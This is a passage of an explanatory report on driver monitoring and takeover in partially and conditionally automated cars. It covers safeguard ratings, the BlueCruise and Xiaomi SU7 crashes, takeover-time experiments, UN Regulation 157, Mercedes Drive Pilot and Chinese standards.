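Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned that the car required a small movement of the wheel, and they stopped the reminder more quickly. But from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it, they looked away more, did other things more and had both hands off the wheel more often.

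Autopilot went through its full warning sequence 16 times, each time locking the driver out for the rest of the trip. One driver caused 12 of these lockouts. Safeguards also have to work for drivers like this one, who are hard to see in averages.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, also drew an optimistic lesson. Escalating warnings that combine sight and sound clearly change what drivers do, so a system designed to prompt the right behaviour might succeed.

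### How IIHS rated the safeguards

In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems from nine carmakers. None earned the top rating of good, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (IIHS, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

The only system rated acceptable was Teammate, on the Lexus LS. General Motors' Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated marginal. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving each scored poor on five of the seven criteria, according to Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn’t Making Drivers Safer, Report Says*. Teammate was only marginal at driver monitoring and owed its overall rating to other features, such as its attention reminders.

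IIHS rates a system good only if it monitors both the driver's gaze and hands, among other requirements. IIHS also looks at what happens when the driver doesn't respond and whether other safety features stay on. IIHS (2024) noted that many systems worked even with seat belts unfastened or vital safety features switched off.

IIHS rated Ford's BlueCruise poor. The NTSB says that IIHS rated it favourably compared with other makers' systems, but both can be true because most of the systems were rated poor. The ratings are based on each system's design, and nobody has yet shown that cars with better ratings crash less. Software updates may have changed some systems since the tests.

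### What insurance claims can show

IIHS calls partial automation a convenience feature and says in its ratings guide, *Partial automation safeguards*, that no evidence shows it makes driving safer. By contrast, many studies have found that cars with crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, crash less often.

The effect of partial automation is hard to isolate because cars that have it usually have automatic braking too. A fair test compares cars that have only automatic braking with similar cars that also steer themselves. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that analyses insurance claims, found no clear reduction in crashes from partial automation beyond that from automatic braking and similar features.

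Claims data could easily miss a real effect, though. An insurer knows which features a car has, but usually not whether the driver was using them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 15% of a car's crashes happen on motorways and that automation is on for 40% of those crashes. If the automation prevented half of the crashes that would happen while it was on, total claims would fall by only 3%. Differences between the people who buy each version of a car could hide a decrease or an increase that small, so the finding doesn't show that partial automation is harmless.

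### The BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia

In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the crashes.

On 24 February, a Honda was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Its driver was very drunk, though the NTSB couldn't establish why he had stopped. Another motorist changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. The Ford then hit it at 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

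The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout. Over the last 30 seconds he had looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in total.

The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again at eight seconds. He evidently looked up each time, because the warnings didn't escalate. At the second warning he was about 880 feet from the Honda, on a straight, lit road. An alert driver needs roughly half that distance to stop from that speed. Drivers take longer at night to realise that a vehicle ahead is stationary, but he gave himself little chance by returning to the screen.

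On 3 March, a driver stopped behind a disabled Toyota in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia to help its driver. A Ford hit his car at 72 mph, in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, killing both men. The Ford's driver had been drinking, and the NTSB found that cannabis might have worsened her impairment.

Her monitoring data are more troubling than those from San Antonio. The software recorded her, with high confidence, as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. But a cabin image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators seated a driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone there, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

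Both cars also relied on the driver more than most owners would have known. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because it might otherwise brake suddenly for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the system to recognise a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The owner's manual did not clearly explain either limitation.

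The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and linked that failure to overreliance on the automation. It concluded that each driver had enough opportunity to see the hazard and act. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. The contributing factors in Philadelphia were the driver's speed and Ford's decision to let drivers use BlueCruise so far above the speed limit.

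The agency recommended that Ford's monitoring detect repeated short glances and phones in the driver's line of sight, and warn drivers sooner. It also wanted emergency braking, which drivers could turn off, to stay on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the time.

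### Would better monitoring be enough?

The argument for better monitoring is that Ford's system had specific weaknesses that can be fixed. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, already sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. A car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for ten seconds in total within any 30. That count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Cars must also detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

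The San Antonio driver would probably have broken the ten-second rule, so a system built to that standard might have warned him again. A system that detects phone use might have alerted the driver in Philadelphia. Drivers in the month-long Tesla study responded to reminders within about three seconds on average, which also suggests that warnings might have helped. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, while the US has no performance standard for driver monitoring.

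However, both Ford drivers had received a warning less than 30 seconds before they crashed. The San Antonio driver looked up after the warning but didn't keep watching, and a stricter system might have had the same result. The Tesla volunteers had similarly learned to stop an alert and go back to what they were doing. A camera can correct some of this if the system requires longer looks, but it can't detect whether a driver facing forward is thinking about the road. Bainbridge's doubts about human monitoring would apply to that driver too.

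There is better evidence that weak monitoring fails than that strong monitoring would fail. The month-long Volvo and Tesla studies used cars that checked steering torque, so they provide little evidence about good cameras. The BlueCruise crashes did involve a camera, but one driver was drunk and the software accepted glances of a fifth of a second. Two crashes also can't show how often the camera helped. A fair test would compare crash rates on the same roads between cars that differ only in how strictly they monitor the driver.

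The NTSB argues that carmakers should do more than monitor the driver. It cites research by Fuchs and others (2024) in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the car, although the car kept less precisely to the centre of its lane. That advantage is lost when drivers take their hands off the wheel. Carmakers can also make cars rely less on the driver. A new federal standard for automatic emergency braking covers a car approaching a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark, and a car that met it might have slowed in San Antonio whether or not its driver had looked up.

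## How long drivers need to take over: simulator and test-track experiments

A driver in a Level 3 car may read or watch a film, unlike the Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia, who were supposed to be watching the road. The car therefore has to give enough notice before the driver has to take over. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on takeovers, nearly all in driving simulators. On average, people brake or steer within three seconds of the request. That average is a poor guide for carmakers, because some people take much longer and someone who has begun to brake may not yet know what is happening.

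### From the signal to steady control

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet when the car issues a takeover request because a crash blocks the lane ahead. The driver has to notice the signal, look up, put the tablet down and get their hands and feet back on the controls. They also have to understand what is wrong and where the other traffic is, choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. They may then need more time before they can steer steadily again.

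Takeover time is the time from the request to take over to the driver's first deliberate control input. In their review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues note that researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. Smaller movements may only steady the car.

The stages overlap, so a driver can reach that point without completing the earlier ones. A driver who brakes hard when the alarm sounds, before seeing what is ahead, has a very short takeover time but almost no situation awareness, and might cause a crash if another car is close behind.

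Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured how quickly drivers took over separately from how well they drove afterwards. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times on a motorway at 100 km/h, with seven seconds before the car would reach a crash. Drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner. How well they then drove depended more on their spare capacity, meaning how much more they could handle than the situation demanded.

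Takeover time does not include the last stage, when drivers regain steady control of the car. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers' control stayed unsteady well after they had taken over.

### Five seconds or seven

The time budget is the time between the request to take over and the moment the car reaches the hazard or its own limit. *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) is an early and influential test of two budgets. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The volunteers did a visual search task on a tablet, and the researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring.

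After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up, either five or seven seconds before the car would hit the wreck. A second group encountered the same crash while driving manually, without a warning tone.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed after automation | 15 | 13 |
| Average time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
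| Average time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration here includes both braking and swerving, so a high figure means a violent manoeuvre. Drivers given two more seconds braked about a second later, which left them only about one extra second to stop or change lanes. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder for a car in the blind spot. The researchers had kept the middle lane empty, so the drivers who didn't look had no car to hit there.

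The experiment provides stronger evidence for the harmful effect of automation on drivers' reactions than for the benefit of having seven seconds instead of five. Even with seven seconds, drivers who had been using the tablet manoeuvred about twice as hard as people driving by hand with five. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups could have been due to chance, and the groups driving by hand had only five and eight people. Many later researchers gave drivers seven seconds, even though Gold and colleagues had found that drivers still struggled with that much time.

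### What makes a takeover slower

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. The highest, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so its drivers had little reason to hurry. At the low end, volunteers who had to brake as soon as they saw a red stop sign averaged 0.87 seconds. Much of the range therefore reflects what researchers asked people to do. Individual drivers' times vary even more than these averages.

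Zhang and colleagues also looked at experiments that changed only one condition. The table shows how much each change lengthened or shortened the average takeover time.

| Change | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with being alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
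| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others.

A handheld device probably adds so much time because the driver has to move it out of the way. Further work by some of the same researchers found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the signal. A phone conversation had little effect by comparison. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers in dense traffic took over in 3.52 seconds on average with no other task and 3.66 seconds during a phone call. In light traffic with no call, they took 2.58 seconds.

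Drivers respond faster on short notice, because with more time they first check their mirrors and settle into the seat. Takeover times measured with short notice therefore show roughly how fast drivers can act, while those measured with long notice also include time drivers choose to take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that takeover times varied widely when drivers were not hurried. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than those under pressure, depending on how engaged they were in another task.

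There is less evidence about fatigue. Zhang and colleagues had to leave drowsiness out because many studies did not record it. The result for closed eyes is the nearest substitute, but a volunteer who closes their eyes for an experiment is probably still awake. Someone who has dozed off on a dull motorway might need much longer to take over. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions with more caution.

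### Why the average is the wrong design figure

The longer a driver takes to respond, the harder the car must brake to stop in time. A car at 120 km/h covers 33.3 metres a second, so with a seven-second time budget the obstacle is 233 metres away at the takeover request. If the car keeps its speed *v* until the driver brakes, the driver has a distance of *v*(*T* − *t*) in which to stop, where *T* is the time budget and *t* is the takeover time. The steady deceleration needed is *v*² divided by twice that distance, or *a* = *v* / (2(*T* − *t*)).

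| Driver brakes after | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 143 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| 4 s | 100 m | 5.6 m/s² |
| 5 s | 67 m | 8.3 m/s² |
| 5.5 s | 50 m | 11.1 m/s² |

The average driver takes over in 2.7 seconds and can stop with firm but ordinary braking. A driver who needs five seconds has to brake near the limit of a dry road. A driver who needs 5.5 seconds can't stop in time and, braking at 8.3 m/s², reaches the obstacle at about 60 km/h.

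Takeover times usually have a long tail, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. If they followed a log-normal curve, which has such a tail, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds (a typical spread in these experiments), about one driver in 20 would need more than five seconds. If a wet road limited braking to 5 m/s², drivers would have to brake within 3.7 seconds, and about one in six would be too late. The exact shares depend on the assumed curve, but a time budget that suits the average driver can be too short for many others.

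The experiments may also underestimate how long the slowest drivers take. A driver cannot record a takeover time longer than the time budget, because by then the car has reached the obstacle. Some participants never reacted, and researchers left them out of the averages. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that their results cannot establish a safe time budget. Crashes may come from very rare cases, such as a sleeping driver, that a study of a few dozen alert volunteers will hardly ever include.

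In practice, the driver might steer around the obstacle, or the car might slow down while it waits, so a late response need not end in a crash. More notice also greatly reduces the braking needed. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds, so someone travelling at 120 km/h who brakes after five seconds would need to decelerate at only 3.3 m/s² to stop in time.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

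Most of these experiments begin with a signal to take over. A Level 2 driver may get no signal and has to notice that they need to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The drivers supervised a car that drove very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid.

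The researchers had explained the system's limits and told drivers they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders during the drive kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 39%.

Paying attention would have been enough for these drivers to notice something in the lane, but to act they also had to realise that their car would not deal with it. The car had driven well for half an hour, so they had reason to expect that it would. By the time they saw that it would not, it may have been too late to brake or steer. This is an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but wrongly predicts what the automation will do.

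Further analysis of the 76 drives supports that explanation. Only drivers with high trust in the system crashed, and some hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded.

Simulator research has also found later responses to milder hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when the automation was on. When driving manually, most acted before the hazard had fully developed.

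A takeover request can correct drivers' false expectation that the car will handle the problem. In another test-track experiment, the request came before the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal roadworks. All the drivers turned the automation off well in advance, and nobody crashed. They also had more time than the drivers who received no request, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the instruction itself.

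The 28% figure is not an estimate of how often owners crash, since a driver might reasonably choose to run over a rubbish bag, and people on a test track may assume that the researchers will keep them safe. But if even a few drivers on real roads wait for the car in the same way, better monitoring of their eyes and hands will not be enough. Victor and colleagues concluded that cars should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must take an active part.

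### How well the experiments match real driving

Volunteers in takeover experiments usually know that a request is coming, and many have practised. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition. Drivers respond about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, so repeated trials make them look quicker than they would be on the road, where the owner of a Level 3 car might go for months without an urgent request.

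The sessions are also short. In the 57-driver simulator experiment, the takeover request came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Drivers can become absorbed in a task in that time, but they can't grow bored or build the trust that comes from weeks of uneventful driving. In the month-long road studies, some drivers' habits changed well after the first week.

The lack of danger in a simulator may have the opposite effect, making volunteers respond more slowly than they would in traffic. The two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured them well enough to know. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

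Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, in which the average time was only 1.14 seconds. They treat this as a sign that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But the manufacturers' drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so their times may be a poor guide to how quickly the owner of a Level 3 car would stop reading a book and take over.

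The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute times. If a handheld tablet slows drivers' takeovers in a simulator, it probably slows them in a car too, though the delay may not be exactly 1.33 seconds.

### Warnings in stages

One proposed remedy is to use two signals, the first warning drivers that they will soon be needed and the second telling them to take over. A driver reading on a tablet could put it away after the first signal, before time became short, which would remove one of the largest delays. Drivers who could anticipate a request responded half a second faster, which supports the idea, though only a few studies measured this effect.

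The car has to detect the problem early enough to send the first signal. It may have the end of a motorway on its map, but it can't give 20 seconds' notice (667 metres at 120 km/h) of a crash that appears from behind a lorry. Warnings that come too early can also seem like false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore them.

The first stage could instead ask the person to supervise. Gold, Damböck and colleagues studied this in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, with 32 drivers and a comparison group of 16. When the car reached a limit, drivers had to monitor it, either with their hands on the wheel or only by watching, instead of taking over completely. This avoids an abrupt change of control when the automation can still do most of the driving. However, it puts the driver in the same position as the people who watched an obstacle approach and waited for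 the car to act. A request to "watch the road" would need to make clear what the car might fail to do.

Drivers looking at a screen can easily miss a takeover icon, so a sound or vibration should accompany it. Signals that also show where the hazard is have not made drivers take over faster, although they might help them choose a better manoeuvre.

### Time budgets adapted to the driver

A car could also give slower drivers more notice. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) proposes a time budget that adds a buffer for completing the manoeuvre to the takeover time the car predicts. With a buffer of 5.5 seconds, a driver predicted to respond in 2.5 seconds would get 8 seconds' notice, and one predicted to need 5 seconds would get 10.5.

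A fixed time budget for taking over is hard to choose. In the studies that the earlier review compares, researchers recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds, but they used different speeds, tasks and measures of success, and some put comfort above speed. In one experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint looked for a suitable buffer using the same simulator design as before, with 57 drivers, three levels of traffic and three levels of mental demand. Denser traffic made drivers brake harder and feel less safe, even though the time budget was always seven seconds. Manoeuvres were safest and drivers were most satisfied when the buffer was about five to six seconds.

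Every driver had a fixed budget of seven seconds, so only those who took over within about two seconds had a buffer of five or more. These drivers may have done better because they were more alert or more skilful. The experiment doesn't show that a slow driver would do equally well with the same buffer. To test that, researchers would have to give slow drivers longer budgets and compare their results with those of similar drivers who got seven seconds.

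The car would also need to predict takeover time reliably. In their review, Liang and colleagues identify the most practical clues as where the driver's hands and feet are and where the driver is looking, and describe heart-rate sensors as still experimental. A system might easily detect a tablet in the driver's hands but miss that the driver is half asleep. Takeover time is likely to be hardest to predict for the slowest drivers, who most need the extra time.

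Sensor range also limits the time budget. At 120 km/h, the car must detect a problem 350 metres ahead to give the driver 10.5 seconds' notice. If its sensors can't reach that far, it has to drive more slowly or keep the driver readier to respond. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and a ban on handheld tasks wherever an urgent request is possible. Watching a film on a mounted screen would leave the driver's hands free, whereas a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres at that speed. No practical time budget may be long enough for a driver who has fallen asleep, so the car must be able to stop safely without a response.

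## Handing back control with and without notice: Mercedes Drive Pilot and the Xiaomi SU7 crash

UN Regulation 157 sets out how a Level 3 car must alert the driver to take over and how long it must wait, and requires it to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to meet the regulation, with its Drive Pilot system, but left the system out of its updated models in 2026. Level 2 cars don't have to give any such notice. In a fatal crash in China in March 2025, the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 had at most about four seconds' warning.

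### The hand-off under UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without the driver's help. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the adoption of an amendment that raised the speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. The amendment took effect in January 2023. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

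The driver has to switch the system on deliberately, and the car must refuse unless certain conditions are met. The driver must be belted in and able to take over. The car must have no relevant faults, and its recorder must be working. The weather must suit the system, and the road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally ask the driver immediately to take over.

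The car also has to keep checking that the driver is available. Unbuckling the belt or leaving the seat for more than a second triggers a takeover request. The system must also give a warning if it has not detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system must ask the driver to take over. The rules therefore allow up to 55 seconds between a driver falling asleep and the car beginning to stop. At 130 km/h the car would travel two kilometres in that time, with the system still driving.

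The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the sequence is:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, turns off films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning more urgent and adds a vibration or similar signal if moving |
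| 10 seconds at the earliest | Turns on its hazard lights and starts to stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays put until someone drives it away |

The stop is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. After a severe fault, it may begin the manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds.

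The ten seconds are the shortest time between the takeover request and the point when the car normally starts to stop, and a hazard may be closer than that. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before getting there. A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so the request would have to come more than half a kilometre ahead. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough. For unexpected roadworks or a fallen load, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem, which may be much closer.

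Even then, the car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which the system operates, rather than rely on the driver to avoid it. In the simulator experiments with five and seven seconds' notice, by contrast, the automation left it to the driver to avoid the wreck. Under the regulation, the car should come to a stop if the driver responds too slowly.

Some hazards leave no time to ask the driver to take over. If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre, braking at full strength if necessary or steering around the hazard. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

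The regulation also specifies how sudden a hazard the car must handle. If a slower vehicle cuts in at a steady speed, after its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds for the car to respond and assumes that it then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car is travelling 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster than the other vehicle, it must avoid a crash if the gap is more than about 12 metres. Drivers in takeover experiments needed an average of 2.7 seconds just to begin responding, so asking them for help would be useless here. The requirement for pedestrians is weaker at high speed. The car must avoid hitting someone who walks across in plain view at up to 60 km/h, but above that it only has to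 try to reduce the risk.

The rules also address the confusion that can follow an override. The controls must guard against accidental deactivation. Once the system is off, the car may not switch automatically to another feature that keeps steering or holding its speed. This forbids what happened in the 111 Autopilot crashes where the steering stopped but the cruise control stayed on.

### Where drivers could use Drive Pilot

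Mercedes met the international requirements in December 2021 and offered Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The system was an option on two expensive models, the S-Class and the electric EQS.

| Version | Top speed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2022 | 60 km/h | Dense traffic and queues |
| US, from late 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Certain highways in California and Nevada, in daylight, clear weather and heavy traffic |
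| Germany, update planned for early 2025 | 95 km/h | Flowing traffic on the motorway network, under certain conditions |

The American version also needed a car in front to follow, ArenaEV reports. The German update covered more than 13,000 km of motorway, according to Ekovitrin's *Mercedes-Benz Almanya'da 95 km/s Seviye 3 otonom sürüş için onay aldı*, a Turkish account of the company's announcement. While the system drove, the person could legally watch television, read a newspaper or work, but not sleep, because they still had to take over when asked.

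To make this possible, Mercedes installed duplicate steering, braking and electrical systems, more than 35 sensors and a map detailed enough to locate the car within a few centimetres. It also developed turquoise exterior lights to show other drivers and the police that the system was driving. California and Nevada approved the lights in late 2023, but Germany had not yet approved them when Mercedes announced the faster version of its system.

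Before Drive Pilot's American launch, Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while it was driving. This does not cover every crash with Drive Pilot on, since another driver may be at fault or the owner may have ignored a request to take over.

Little is publicly known about how much owners used Drive Pilot or how often it crashed. The fleet may also have been too small to show whether it crashed more often than average. If 2,000 owners each used it for 20 hours a year at an average of 20 mph, they would cover 800,000 miles a year in total. At the US average of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 900,000 miles without a crash to show that a system is no worse than average. The distance needed is probably longer, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

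### Why Mercedes and BMW stepped back

Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026, as reported in electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). The updated S-Class and EQS arrived without it. Dnistran noted in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that no other private car in the US offered an eyes-off system.

BMW seems to have made the same choice. S&P Global (2026) referred in April to BMW's "former" Personal Pilot L3 and said the carmaker's newer Level 2 system, which allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, costs a fraction as much.

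Mercedes attributed the withdrawal to weak demand and high production costs. Jörg Burzer, its chief technology officer, later said the company had been too early and that the narrow conditions in which the system worked gave customers too little benefit. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also mentions changes among Mercedes's suppliers. None of these reasons concerns crashes or drivers who failed to take over. A company has little incentive to publicise a safety problem, but the withdrawal isn't evidence of one.

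Reports differ on whether Mercedes will return to Level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* describes a plan to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4, which Burzer doesn't expect in production cars until after 2030. But Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and Auto.cz reports that Burzer was still discussing one in October 2026. Mercedes has not given a date, so it is more accurate to say that it has paused Level 3 than that it has abandoned it.

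In the meantime, it is introducing a Level 2 system called MB.Drive Assist Pro. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected Californian owners were due to get early access in December 2026, and the rest of the US in spring 2027. Germany is due to get it in the first half of 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany*. The system also helps on city streets, and a related feature allows hands-free driving on some highways at up to 85 mph. Drivers must supervise the car at all times, whereas American owners could once look away at 40 mph.

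### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui Province, killing the three university students inside. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 feature. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road.

Xiaomi published a log of the car's data. The times below come from the accounts of it in CarNewsChina (2025) and Carscoops.

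| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA comes on at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle warning; the car begins to brake |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering left 22.06 degrees with 31% brake pressure |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers right 1.06 degrees with 38% brake pressure |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; last recorded speed 97 km/h |

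Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, reported that the obstacle warning came two to four seconds before the collision. At 116 km/h a car covers 64 to 129 metres in that time. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would stop it about 65 metres after the warning, but only if the braking began immediately.

If the log is right, the driver responded within about a second, much sooner than the 2.7-second average in takeover experiments. The log gives only whole seconds, so the delay could have been almost two. At 97 km/h, the car still had about 70% of the kinetic energy it had at 116 km/h. Harder braking would have reduced the impact speed, but the driver also had to work out where to steer. A driver who took the average time to respond might have hit the barrier before touching the controls.

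The driver had received two earlier warnings about attention, so distraction may have contributed. But the last one came more than seven minutes before the crash, so it is weak evidence of where the driver was looking just before impact. The driver was also not the car's registered owner and may have known less about the car's limits.

A Level 3 car would have had to stop for the closed lane even if the driver didn't respond. Drive Pilot would not necessarily have prevented this crash, though, because it didn't work at 116 km/h and the driver would have been in control from the start.

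### What comes from Xiaomi and what comes from investigators

The second-by-second timeline comes from Xiaomi rather than from an official investigation. According to Gizmochina (2025), the company gave its data to the police on 31 March and said it had not had access to the car. Shen reported for the Chinese news site Jiemian that authorities in the city of Tongling had set up an investigation team, but they do not appear to have published a conclusion. The public can't usually see crash reports in China, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, which is about a later collision.

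The log shows when the car issued a warning, but not whether its sensors could have detected the roadworks sooner. People who identified themselves as relatives said the doors had locked and the battery had caught fire. Xiaomi replied that the doors had mechanical releases and that the fire probably hadn't started in the battery. The log can't resolve this dispute, so investigators would need to examine the car.

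Officials did publish the causes of another Level 2 crash, in which a Changan Qiyuan A07 hit a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi Province in October 2025, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car had failed to detect the lorry. Investigators named overreliance on the system and distraction as the main causes, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. This does not mean that the Xiaomi driver was equally inattentive.

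### China's rules since the crash

Less than three weeks after the Xiaomi crash, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their assistance systems could do or advertise them as autonomous driving. The ministry has since issued two mandatory standards, though neither was in force at the end of 2026.

The Level 2 standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets requirements for the systems, data recording, communication with the driver and user training, according to Global Times' *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). City News Service describes the new rules as a response to driver monitoring that relied only on steering torque, and says they undermine marketing terms such as "L2.9" and "hands-free operation". About 70% of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 systems in 2026.

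The standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that a system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person. Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*.

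China had already issued its first conditional Level 3 permits in December 2025, for one Changan model and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. The Changan could operate at Level 3 at up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on certain Beijing roads. The permits were for trials by designated fleet operators, so they did not make Level 3 available to ordinary buyers.

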